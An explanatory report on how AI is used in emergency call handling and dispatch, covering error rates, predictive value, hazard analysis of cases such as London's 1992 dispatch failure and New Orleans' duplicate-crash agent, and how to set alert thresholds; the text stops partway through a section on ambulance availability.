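# AI decision support in emergency dispatch: errors, false alarms, attacks and testing

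## How an emergency call becomes a dispatch, and where AI is used

Emergency dispatch is the work of answering calls for help and sending an ambulance, police car or fire engine to the right address. It takes place in a dispatch centre, which American documents call a public safety answering point (PSAP) or an emergency communications center (ECC). Some operators are call-takers, who question the caller, and others are dispatchers, who assign units, though in small centres one person does both. All of them use computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the software that records incidents, shows where units are and proposes or logs assignments.

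Dispatch centres relied on software long before AI. Older programs follow rules written by people, such as which question to ask after a given answer. Newer ones learn from large numbers of past recordings or texts, and can turn speech into text, estimate how ill a patient is, or hold a conversation. People often call all of this decision support, though the term strictly means software that advises an operator, who still decides. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls AI "a decision-support tool", but its first example is voice assistants that process calls themselves. How much a mistake matters depends on which kind of software made it and at what point in the call.

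### One call, step by step

When someone in England dials 999, a BT operator asks which service they need and transfers them. If they need an ambulance, the next free call-taker at the regional ambulance service answers, as West Midlands Ambulance Service's *What happens when you call 999* explains. In the United States, NENA, the association of 911 professionals, asks centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20, according to its *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*. Conventional telephone software already handled queues of callers. Seoul's 119 emergency system, for instance, has 720 lines and often switches callers to an automated waiting mode when too many ring at once, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. AI now answers some of the calls that would otherwise wait. New Orleans uses AI more narrowly,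 to screen some duplicate reports of vehicle crashes when no call-taker is free, as TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reported.

The call-taker asks for the address next, before most of the medical questions, in case the line drops. Much of this step is already automatic in SECAmb's *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026), the working manual of South East Coast Ambulance Service. For a landline, the billing address appears on the call-taker's screen. A modern smartphone automatically sends its position, at first as a circle of roughly 3,000 metres' radius, which can shrink to about 5 metres in around 25 seconds. The call-taker has usually answered by then, and must in any case have the caller repeat the address in full. AI can also draw location details from the conversation itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Chungnam Fire Department*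 describes software in South Korea's Chungnam province that picks addresses, place names and building names out of the caller's speech and displays the incident and a route to it on a map. The fire service trained it on local accents and dialects. Repeating the address still matters, because a misheard street name looks no different on the map from a correct one.

Then the call-taker asks what has happened. At SECAmb, the call-taker starts with a few "Nature of Call" questions to catch life-threatening conditions early, then opens the full triage program. British ambulance services use two such programs, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System (AMPDS) and NHS Pathways. Most call-takers are not clinicians, so the program supplies the questions and much of the advice. In NHS Pathways, the questions run from the most dangerous possibilities to the least, according to RCEMLearning's *Emergency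 Operations Centre*. While the call-taker follows the script, AI filters background noise, transcribes and translates the call, and raises a written alert when certain keywords come up. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024, according to an overview by CISA. The same overview says AI translation lets staff in New Orleans and elsewhere process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside interpreter, but it does not explain how the figure was measured.

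AMPDS turns the answers into a code, such as 06E01 for ineffective breathing, and each code carries a priority. SECAmb attaches a provisional priority earlier, to the Nature of Call, so that dispatchers can send help before the questioning ends. Its first and most urgent category, for life-threatening events, has a mean response target of seven minutes, and its second, for emergencies that may be serious, has a mean target of 18 minutes. The third is for urgent cases, and an ambulance should reach nine in ten of them within two hours. The fourth, for less urgent cases, has a limit of three hours, and the fifth gets no ambulance. The difference between the first two categories could decide whether the husband in Brighton lives. At this stage, AI is used to give a second opinion on how sick the patient is or to decide which waiting caller an operator hears first.

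The dispatcher then chooses which unit to send. CAD shows which vehicles are free and can propose one. In British ambulance centres, senior paramedics at a trauma desk also review calls so that specialist teams can be sent sooner. AI is less advanced at this step. In January 2026, South Korea's National Fire Agency announced a plan to build a database of regional firefighting capacity and have AI recommend resources and routes, using drones to help predict where the fire will spread (Yoon, 2026, *South Korea to set up AI-assisted fire response system*).

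Meanwhile, the call-taker stays on the line and talks the woman through chest compressions, using instructions from the triage program. In telephone advice, AI is mostly used to take notes, and on less urgent calls than this one. London Ambulance Service (2025) tried a tool that transcribes its senior paramedics' detailed telephone assessments, which can end in medical advice, a prescription or a referral to a family doctor. SECAmb's *AI pilot aims to improve efficiency and patient care* describes a similar test with the service's control-room clinicians, scheduled to run until February 2026.

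The incident keeps changing before and after the crew arrives. Other people report the same collapse, callers ask when help will come, and someone cancels the request. Operators log all this in CAD and pass it to the crew. AI can monitor these updates too. At Hamilton County 911 in Tennessee, software alerts supervisors when it detects keywords that suggest a critical incident, and they can then listen to the call live.

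### Four levels of authority

It helps to sort systems by how much they can do before an operator steps in, because testers can't judge how dangerous software could be from the step of the call alone. For example, two programs can both work on priority, but one shows a score to a call-taker while the other reorders the queue.

At the lowest level, the software records or transcribes calls. In March 2026, West Yorkshire Police became the first force in England and Wales to go live with a system that extracts information from past control-room calls, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026). The system transcribes and summarises calls and labels them by topic, while trained staff still make operational decisions, according to Police Professional's *West Yorkshire Police deploys AI in control rooms*. A transcription error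 makes the record inaccurate. It can also change the response if an operator reads the transcript during the call, and a system used that way in practice belongs one level up.

At the next level, software advises an operator, who still hears the caller and can reject the advice. The Scottish Ambulance Service, which takes over 1.5 million phone calls a year, described a pilot of such software in its *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*. The reasoning is that patients' words do not always match the severity of their illness, and that a program trained on many past calls may detect signs a call-taker would miss. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

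That safeguard weakens once software ranks or routes calls, because an operator cannot correct the ranking of a call that has not reached anyone yet. Seoul began piloting a callbot in July 2025 that can take up to 240 waiting calls at the same time. According to Smart City Korea's *AI가 119 신고 받아 골든타임 확보한다* (2025), it asks for the type and place of the incident, passes urgent reports to a dispatcher first, and combines similar reports from the same area. The alternative in Seoul was a recorded waiting mode that did not rank callers by need, so it is fairer to compare the callbot with that recording than with an operator who answers at once.

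Software has the most authority when it handles an entire call without a person. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant answers every call to the police non-emergency number. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that it answers questions when it can, transfers other callers to the right person, and sends possibly life-threatening calls to a 911 dispatcher. If it mistakes an emergency for a routine matter, no operator may learn of the call.

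One product may operate at several levels. According to Police1, the American supplier Prepared, now part of the police-equipment company Axon, sells a voice assistant for non-emergency calls, keyword detection for emergency calls, and tools for dispatchers and quality reviewers. A centre that buys the whole package needs to judge each function separately, because good transcription does not show that the system routes calls safely.

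### AI on non-emergency lines

Most of the software that handles calls without a human call-taker works on non-emergency numbers, which people use for noise complaints, stray dogs and parking. The centres that answer emergency calls usually answer these lines too, often with the same staff. By Prepared's own informal count, only about 6% of centres have call-takers dedicated to non-emergency lines, so elsewhere the same people have to divide their attention between permit questions and house fires.

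The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon takes around 500,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year for 32 agencies, and it was leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. In spring 2026 it tested an AI assistant named Ava on six of its lines. Brian Carrara, an assistant chief at Salem Fire, which runs the centre, discussed the first month in *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026). Ava was handling 60.7% of calls, above the target of at least 40%. Callers reach a person if they say "dispatcher" three times or if there is a gunshot in the background. Carrara said Ava could also detect anxiety in a caller's voice and ask about it.

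The 60.7% figure measures workload. It does not show how many of those callers had an emergency, or whether any gave up. People with emergencies sometimes call the wrong number, or start with a noise complaint that turns out to be an assault, so every one of these systems needs a way to recognise an emergency. The minutes of Westcomm (2026), a regional centre in Massachusetts, describe its arrangements in unusual detail. Its assistant, from Prepared, follows a separate workflow for each type of call, with routing rules that each town can set. It transfers the caller at once for medical, fire or threat calls, when the caller is frustrated or asks for a person, and after repeated misunderstandings. Staff planned to test it in quiet periods and in a sandbox, a copy cut off from live calls. They also expected to move its transcripts by hand into one of the centre's existing systems, which adds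 another step where an address could be entered incorrectly. By August the centre was preparing a phased rollout, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

Other places have people oversee the assistant more closely, at least at first. Police in Akron, Ohio, have staff review the details their assistant collects before officers respond (*Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*), and 911 callers there still speak to a person. In Colorado Springs, dispatchers and the supplier's team monitored the assistant throughout testing (KRDO, *CSPD tests AI agent on non-emergency calls*, 2026). This is sensible, though a monitored test gives little evidence of how the assistant will perform once monitoring stops. The use of these assistants is spreading quickly. Boulder's police announced one called Ashley in October 2026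 (Ankeney, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026), and police in Scottsdale, Arizona, have announced another (City of Scottsdale, *Scottsdale police to launch AI-assisted system for non-emergency calls*).

### How many centres use AI, and why

The most recent US figure on AI use comes from a trade survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

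The 42% is safer to read as a sign of interest than as a count of live systems. It combines centres that use AI every day with centres that are only considering it, and "evaluating" might mean little more than sitting through a supplier's demonstration. The percentage describes centres, but individuals answered, so one large centre could be counted several times. People who already care about AI may also be more likely to reply.

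Growth has been fast. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed, overworked 911 dispatch centers* summarises an earlier count by the news service Stateline, which found fewer than a dozen localities in seven states using or testing AI in their 911 centres. European interest is similar. In 2023, EENA, the European emergency number association, asked dispatch centres and suppliers where AI could help most. They pointed to language detection, transcription and interpretation, and triage, according to EENA's *AI Special Project Final Report*.

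The main reason centres give for using AI is a shortage of staff. In a 2025 survey of 1,379 people who work in dispatch centres, 74% reported open positions, 58% reported difficulty hiring, and burnout was the top staffing concern, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. The previous edition had 841 responses and found 82% of centres understaffed, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New survey offers insight on the 911 profession*. NENA ran the survey with Carbyne, which sells call-handling software and so has an interest in the problem, but numbers this high make the shortage hard to doubt. During a surge, urgent and trivial calls pass through the same queue with too few people to triage them, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* from NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency.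 A centre that adopts AI because it lacks staff will also have few people to spare for testing it.

### Counting correct and incorrect alerts

However much authority the software has, it can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a real emergency that it fails to flag or ranks too low. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert or report of an emergency that does not exist. The figures below are invented, and show how a program might perform when listening to 1,000 calls for cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping.

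| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| No alert | 4 (misses) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the emergency is among all calls, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the program flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other calls that it correctly does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real. It is much lower than sensitivity or specificity, at 16 of 65, or about 25%, so an operator who acts on every alert will be wrong about three times out of four.

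The cause is the low base rate of arrests. A small error rate among 980 ordinary calls produces more alerts than a high success rate among 20 arrests. If the same program is used on a line where only 5 calls in 1,000 are arrests, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it finds 4 of the 5 and raises about 50 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to roughly 7%. A supplier's positive predictive value from one centre therefore does not apply to another with a different proportion of arrests.

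Overall accuracy, the share of calls that the program gets right, is the least useful measure. It is 94.7% in the table, but a program that never raised an alert would score 98% and miss all twenty arrests.

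## How dispatch errors harm people

Accuracy figures count every miss equally, but some misses do more harm than others. When software misses a cardiac arrest, the patient comes to almost no harm if a call-taker recognises it ten seconds later, but may die if the software has already sent the caller to the back of a queue. Someone should therefore list the ways a system's errors could hurt people before it is tested. Safety engineers call these situations hazards, and testers use the list to decide what to look for.

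In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned how to assess software that listens for cardiac arrest on calls to the Welsh Ambulance Service. They would analyse the hazards of the whole service, turn them into requirements for the software and its screens, and only then test it in simulation. Starting with the service exposes problems that a test on recordings can hide. For example, the software had learned from Danish, Swedish, American and Australian calls, but some callers in Wales speak Welsh. Few cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh, and there may be too few to train on. A high score on English recordings would not show whether the software works on Welsh calls.

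A workable list of dispatch errors has one line for each error, with what went wrong, what happens to the patient next, who could notice the error, and how soon. The timing matters a great deal because dispatch errors usually injure patients by delaying their care.

### What a minute of delay costs

The best figures on delay come from cardiac arrest, because many countries keep registries of who survived. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, analysed 553,426 arrests in Japan. For each extra minute of ambulance response time, the odds of being alive a month later with good brain function fell by 11%. Odds are the number of patients with that outcome divided by the number without it. The losses compound, so a five-minute delay multiplies the odds by 0.89 five times, cutting them by about 44%. The size of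 the effect depended on what bystanders did for the patient.

Other estimates differ, partly because researchers timed different things. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* covered 4,278 cases in Taipei and found that each minute's delay in advanced life support lowered the chance of leaving hospital alive by 7%. *Identifying the relative importance of predictors of survival* measured the time from collapse to the start of chest compressions and found that survival halved in the first ten minutes, or about 7% a minute. *Characteristics, survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in young adults* found a much steeper drop in Sweden, at 26% per minute of delay to compressions.

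A bystander can follow the call-taker's instructions and start compressions before the ambulance arrives. When nobody recognises a cardiac arrest, the patient loses that help as well as a fast ambulance.

All these percentages are relative, and most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die however quickly help comes. Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, simulated Stockholm's ambulances and found that arriving one minute sooner raised survival from 3.9% to 4.6%, or 7 more survivors in every 1,000 arrests. If the gain were the same for the roughly 28,000 people whom British ambulance services try to resuscitate each year, it would save nearly 200 of them.

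None of this comes from an experiment. People who live far from an ambulance station may differ in other ways that affect survival, so some of the association may have other causes. The formulas also break down when stretched. *Timing is survival*, a Norwegian modelling study, takes survival at the average response time and changes it by a fixed percentage for each minute:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀)

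Here S₀ is survival at the average response time t₀, and r is the loss per minute. For Bergen, the model predicts that calling ten minutes earlier would raise survival from 47.7% to 98.5%, which is not believable. Per-minute figures can show which errors are serious, but they cannot predict how many patients a particular system will save.

Testers also need to check when the measured response time begins. According to *Quantifying discrepancies between EMS time intervals in the Swedish Registry*, the recommended measure runs from the moment the call connects to the dispatch centre until the first unit arrives, but an alternative starts only when a unit is sent. The alternative leaves out delays caused by errors during the call. If a call-taker spends four minutes on the wrong questions and the ambulance then takes seven minutes to arrive, the recorded response time is only seven minutes.

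### Five errors and who could catch them

A missed or dropped call leaves the patient without help until somebody tries again. The cause may be a full queue, a broken connection, or software that closes the call as a duplicate. If the line goes dead, the caller notices at once and can redial, unless the caller is the patient or is hiding from someone. Staff can notice later if the phone system lists unanswered calls, but they may not have time to return them until the rush is over. NTIA describes automated systems that capture the details of people who hang up and rank them for a return call. If the software has told the caller that help is already on the way, neither the caller nor the staff have a reason to call back.

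Giving a call too low a priority is a common human error, and much decision support is meant to reduce it. Call-takers fail to recognise around 25% of cardiac arrests, according to Sujan and colleagues, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* gives the same figure as an upper limit. If South East Coast Ambulance Service exactly met its mean response targets, a cardiac arrest placed in the second most urgent category instead of the first would wait 11 minutes longer. At the Japanese rate, that would cut the odds of a good recovery by about 72%, although the true loss over such a long delay is uncertain. The call-taker has the best chance of noticing the error, and can do so within seconds or minutes by continuing to ask about the patient's breathing. Once the caller has hung up, the error is found only when someone calls again or the crew arrives, and by then most of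 the harm has happened.

A wrong location can go unnoticed until the crew arrives. The crew drives to a street with a similar name, finds nobody, and asks the dispatch centre to check. This delays help by the length of the first journey, the time spent correcting the mistake and perhaps part of a second journey. Reading the address back catches many of these errors within seconds, because the caller knows the right answer. If the error isn't caught then, the next sign of it may be another call asking where the ambulance is.

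The dispatcher may also send the wrong unit, or one that is too far away, even when the call-taker has recorded everything correctly. The caller cannot notice this error because they do not know where the other ambulances are. A dispatcher who knows the area might notice it before anyone sets off, and a nearby crew listening to the radio might speak up within a minute or two. Both checks depend on people being free to overrule the software. If the unit lacks the right skills or equipment, nobody may notice until the crew reaches the patient.

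A false alarm that ties up a unit can harm someone unconnected with the original mistake. Suppose an ambulance goes to a building where nothing is wrong, and five minutes later someone collapses in the next street. The call-taker handles the second call perfectly, but the nearest free ambulance is now across town. The dispatcher sees the shortage immediately but usually cannot tell that the first call was a false alarm until the crew reports back. A reviewer who listens only to the second call will find no error, so testing has to track units as well as calls, and each centre needs a separate limit on false alarms, based on how many it can absorb.

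### The London Ambulance Service failure of 1992

One of these errors can lead to others. The best-documented case is the October 1992 breakdown of the London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system, which was conventional software that chose ambulances by written rules. The main account is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

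For months beforehand, staff had used the system with paper copies as a backup. They worked in three divisions, corrected vehicle records by hand, and overrode poor suggestions. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper, merged London's three divisions into one, and rearranged the control room. They separated the staff who assigned ambulances from those who spoke to crews by radio, and told them to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. The software was the same as the week before, but staff could no longer easily correct its mistakes.

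The software needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free, but did not get it. Radio signals failed in some places, crews pressed status buttons in the wrong order or not at all, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff coped while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, more of the vehicle records became wrong, and the software sent several ambulances to one incident or failed to send the closest one. Jobs that crews had already covered reappeared on the waiting list.

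The software also produced exception messages to alert staff to problems that needed attention. Messages that nobody dealt with generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the computers and scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff could easily miss them. At one stage staff cleared the whole queue to speed the system up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

People who had waited too long for an ambulance rang again to ask where it was. These repeat calls added to the load on too few call-takers, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October. This wait did not count towards the national 14-minute response standard, which was measured from when someone took the call. Frustrated crews may have pressed their buttons correctly even less often, which would have made the vehicle records still less accurate.

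Managers had told crews to keep radio conversation to a minimum. During this period, the number of assignments successfully sent to ambulances as data rose, but with so little talk on the radio, nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate ones. Anyone watching only that number would have thought the system was improving.

Two days after the launch, Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1992). She later told Parliament that her explanation at the time, that there had been too many calls, was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). Ambulances had carried fewer patients on both days than on an average day that October. Call numbers, adjusted for repeat calls, were only 6% above average, so much of the extra demand came from the failure itself. The inquiry also concluded that, overall, "the system did what it had been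 designed to do", so a test that only compared the software with its specification might have passed it.

The crash of 4 November was a separate event. Staff had gone back to a partly manual method on 27 October, and it worked reasonably well until the computers locked up shortly after 2 a.m. on the 4th. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The standby computer did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would in that configuration. The disruption was small because the crash happened in the middle of the night.

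Later accounts often say that the failure killed people, and Middlesex University's catalogue of software disasters lists its effect as "Loss of life". Press reports at the time put the death toll at up to 20, and a health workers' union said that the system had "directly led to patients dying". South West Thames Regional Health Authority answered that coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in England, had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. That period began almost a year before the breakdown, so the 26 cases are not a count of deaths linked to it. Just before the report came out, The Independent expected it to mention more than 20 coroners' hearings since the breakdown alone, but giving evidence at a hearing does not mean being found at fault.

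The inquiry found that there were long delays and that no coroner had attributed a death to them. Survival in cardiac arrest falls so quickly that ten minutes of unanswered ringing could still easily have caused a death, but a registry average cannot show whether a particular patient died because of the delay.

### A second emergency inside the New Orleans circle

A hazard list for AI that answers 911 calls could be drawn up from its use in New Orleans. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, has used an AI agent for some crash calls since fall 2023. Many people first heard of it in summer 2026 from a misleading story in the Shreveport Times, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026). The newspaper rewrote the article on 10 August, as Tyler's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), and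 then apologised, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the rules for the agent. The agent answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that has already been reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer except yes, in any language, sends the call back to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the agent says that 911 knows about the crash, asks anyone who is involved or has more information to stay on the line, and tells everyone else that they may hang up. According to Fox News, it cannot end a call, dispatch a unit or decide how urgent a call is. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* omits the condition that all operators must be busy, but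 OPCD states it clearly.

There is a good reason for the filter. In Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, the district's director, Karl Fasold, said a single crash brings in 20 or more calls. A caller reporting a heart attack could end up waiting behind them. Carbyne, which supplies the agent, says that distressed callers got through up to 40 seconds faster on average. Switching the filter off would therefore also carry a risk, though the figure is the company's own.

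A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, which in a city can include homes, bars and several road junctions. The hazards below could occur in that area under the district's rules, whether or not they ever have.

| Situation | What could happen to the caller or patient | Who could notice, and how soon | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second crash happens nearby, and the caller thinks the agent means that one | The caller says yes and hangs up, and nobody sends help | Another caller or a crew at the first crash, by chance; otherwise perhaps nobody | Calls about two similar crashes in one circle |
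| An attack or shooting looks like a crash at first | The caller says yes and leaves before describing it | An operator, if any caller stays on the line | Answers that start with "yes" and then mention a weapon |
| Someone in the known crash stops breathing | The caller waits in the queue, or hangs up without passing it on | The crew, on arrival | How long "yes, but he's stopped breathing" takes to reach a person |
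| Someone collapses in a nearby home | The caller says no and returns to the queue | The caller, at once | Whether the call keeps its place in the queue |
| Crews have cleared the first crash, but CAD still lists it as open | The agent treats a new crash at the same junction as the old one | A dispatcher who checks the old record, perhaps much later | How soon closed incidents stop triggering the agent |
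| The phone's reported position is wrong | A caller from outside the circle gets the crash question | The caller, on hearing the location | Calls with poor location data |

The question puts the person who collapsed at home at less risk than it appears to, because all the operators were busy anyway. The caller loses only the few seconds it takes to answer, provided the call does not go to the back of the queue.

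A second crash is much worse, because everyone involved believes it is already being dealt with. Fasold told Audacy that when a caller says yes and hangs up, the centre does not count the call as abandoned, so staff do not need to ring back. That is reasonable for repeat reports of one collision, but ringing back might have revealed a different one. In OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (2023), Carbyne's technology chief said that the product "sharply reduces the problem of abandoned calls". Some of any reduction could come from no longer counting these hang-ups.

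Human dispatchers also mistake new incidents for ones already reported. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a former flight paramedic, recalled treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until somebody wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead. The call was about a second crash. Wood doubts that AI would notice such a clue, and an agent that asks only one yes-or-no question has little chance to.

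A case like the one in the second row of the table may already have happened. On 1 January 2025, a man drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street in a terrorist attack. Fasold said in the report that GovTech carried that the agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the incident was classed as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. The label alone is weak evidence against the AI, since the police's own notice that day called the attack a "fatal traffic crash" (NOPD, 2025). The routing is harder to explain, because the agent was meant for crashes already reported and these were the first calls about an attack. Another crash may have been open nearby. If so, the attack was a second emergency inside the circle, and the callers did reach a person.

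The district tested the agent for several months before launch, then reviewed every call it handled in the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives, according to Fox News. A reviewer with a recording can tell if the agent misheard a no as a yes, but not if the caller honestly said yes about the wrong crash. To find those errors, the district would have to compare each call with other incidents discovered later inside the same circle.

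In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), Fasold said that if an AI handling a 911 call "messed up, someone could die". Callers who are asked the single question can at least answer no. NTIA describes a broader use of the same idea for disasters such as a building collapse, in which the phone system sends every call from the affected zone to a recorded safety message while callers elsewhere reach a person. Someone having a heart attack inside that zone would hear evacuation advice and would not be asked a question that could direct them elsewhere.

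## Setting limits for misses and false alarms

Once testers know which errors could hurt people, the centre has to decide how many misses and false alarms it will accept. It cannot demand zero of both, because lowering the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, finds more real emergencies but also causes more false alarms. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on acceptable rates. Each centre therefore has to set limits based on its own calls, its vehicles and the accuracy its operators already achieve.

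### How many alerts are real

A supplier can quote sensitivity and specificity, but what operators notice is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real. It follows from the other two figures and the base rate. Suppose a centre takes N calls and a share π of them are real emergencies. The system flags a share Se (its sensitivity) of those πN emergencies, which gives πN × Se true alerts. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the other (1 − π)N calls, where Sp is its specificity. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

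PPV = (π × Se) / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that checks calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service for signs of cardiac arrest. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 were cardiac arrests, a base rate of 0.66%. The program's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 arrests and missed 166. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. Only 944 of the 5,310 alerts, roughly 18%, were for real arrests.

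Even if the program caught every arrest, its PPV would rise only to 20%. At its actual sensitivity, it would need a specificity of 99.4% for half its alerts to be real. Buyers should ask for specificity to at least one decimal place, because a drop from 97.4% to 97.0% would add about 670 false alerts on Copenhagen's calls.

### When an alert is worth raising

PPV describes all the alerts together, while a threshold has to settle what happens on one call. Suppose the program puts the probability of cardiac arrest on a call at p. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, in the same units. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because silence does harm only if the arrest is real. Alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Alerting is better when

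(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for an alert is 1/51, or about 2%. With a ratio of 10 it would be 9%, and with a ratio of 200 it would be 0.5%. At a 2% threshold, about 98% of alerts for calls that just reach the threshold will be false, but the share across all alerts will be lower because many come from calls with much higher scores.

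The ratio of 50 is a judgement about how much inconvenience and risk to other patients is worth accepting to avoid one missed arrest, so nobody can measure it exactly. The people responsible for the service should write the ratio down before they see any test results, or they may be tempted to choose one that makes the system pass.

The harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm both depend on what would happen without the alert. If an operator is also listening and catches three out of four of the arrests that the software misses, the average harm from a software miss falls to a quarter. The ratio of miss harm to false-alarm harm then drops from 50 to 12.5, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 7%. If the same software starts routing calls that no operator has heard, 7% is too high and the threshold should go back to 2%, because no operator is there to catch the misses.

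False alarms can also do less harm than they seem to. Blomberg and colleagues counted 4,283 false alerts among the calls in their trial, but 2,764 of those calls had already received the full cardiac-arrest response, so following the alerts would not have sent any extra help. In police dispatch, a false alarm may do far more harm, because a wrong report of a gunman can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door.

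The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2 in every 100 calls scored at 2% turn out to be arrests. A program can rank calls well without being calibrated. Suppose only 0.5% of the calls it scores at 2% are arrests. A centre with a 2% threshold is acting as if a miss were 199 times as bad as a false alarm. If the true figure is 10%, it is acting as if a miss were only nine times as bad. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none of the 11 that developed models had checked calibration.

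Language models add another difficulty because the confidence they report may bear little relation to how often they are right. *ELICITED* (2026) tested this on hospital triage with five levels of urgency. It defined severe under-triage as placing a patient from the top two levels in the bottom two. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made these errors, but other models did not. A drop in confidence can serve only as a warning, and a centre would still have to check reported confidence against real outcomes before treating it as a probability.

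When scores are not calibrated, testers can choose the threshold from measured errors instead. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), a theoretical study, describes this as one of several options. The tester tries each possible threshold on past calls, counts the misses and false alarms, multiplies each count by a weight for how serious that error is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Copenhagen had 151 other calls for every arrest. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, giving up one percentage point of specificity is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by at least three points. The required gain would be different at a centre with a different base rate, even if it used the same software.

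The harm from a false alarm also changes during the day. When most ambulances are parked at their stations, an unnecessary trip uses some fuel and interrupts a crew's rest. When only one is free, the same trip may leave none for the next patient. If a shortage of ambulances tripled the harm from a false alarm, the 2% threshold would rise to almost 6%.

*Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to sending a second ambulance. It divides the operational cost of the extra vehicle by the rate at which the patient's risk rises with time. The result is the smallest time saving that would justify sending the vehicle. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) treats scarcity as a cap on the total number of true and false alerts, so the best threshold changes with the number of patients.

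A moving alert threshold means that two callers with identical symptoms could get different answers at 4 a.m. and 6 p.m. It also gives testers more settings to check. For software that only advises, it is usually simpler to keep the threshold fixed and let the dispatcher, who can see which vehicles are free, decide what to send.

### What false alarms do to ambulance availability

The Erlang loss formula, which came from telephone engineering, shows how false alarms use up ambulances. *Beyond safety drivers* uses it to work out how many remote drivers a fleet of driverless vehicles needs, and *Dataset on optimizing ambulance deployment and redeployment in Fez-Meknes region, Morocco* uses it to decide how many ambulances an area needs. It takes the number of ambulances, c, and the offered load, a, which is the number of jobs per hour multiplied by the hours each job takes. Six jobs an hour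 that each last an hour make a load of 6. The share of time when every ambulance is busy is

B = (a^c / c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c / c!)

A spreadsheet can avoid the large factorials by starting from B(0) = 1 and adding one ambulance at a time:

B(c) = a × B(c − 1) / (c + a × B(c − 1))

| Ambulances | Offered load | Share of time all are busy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.3% |
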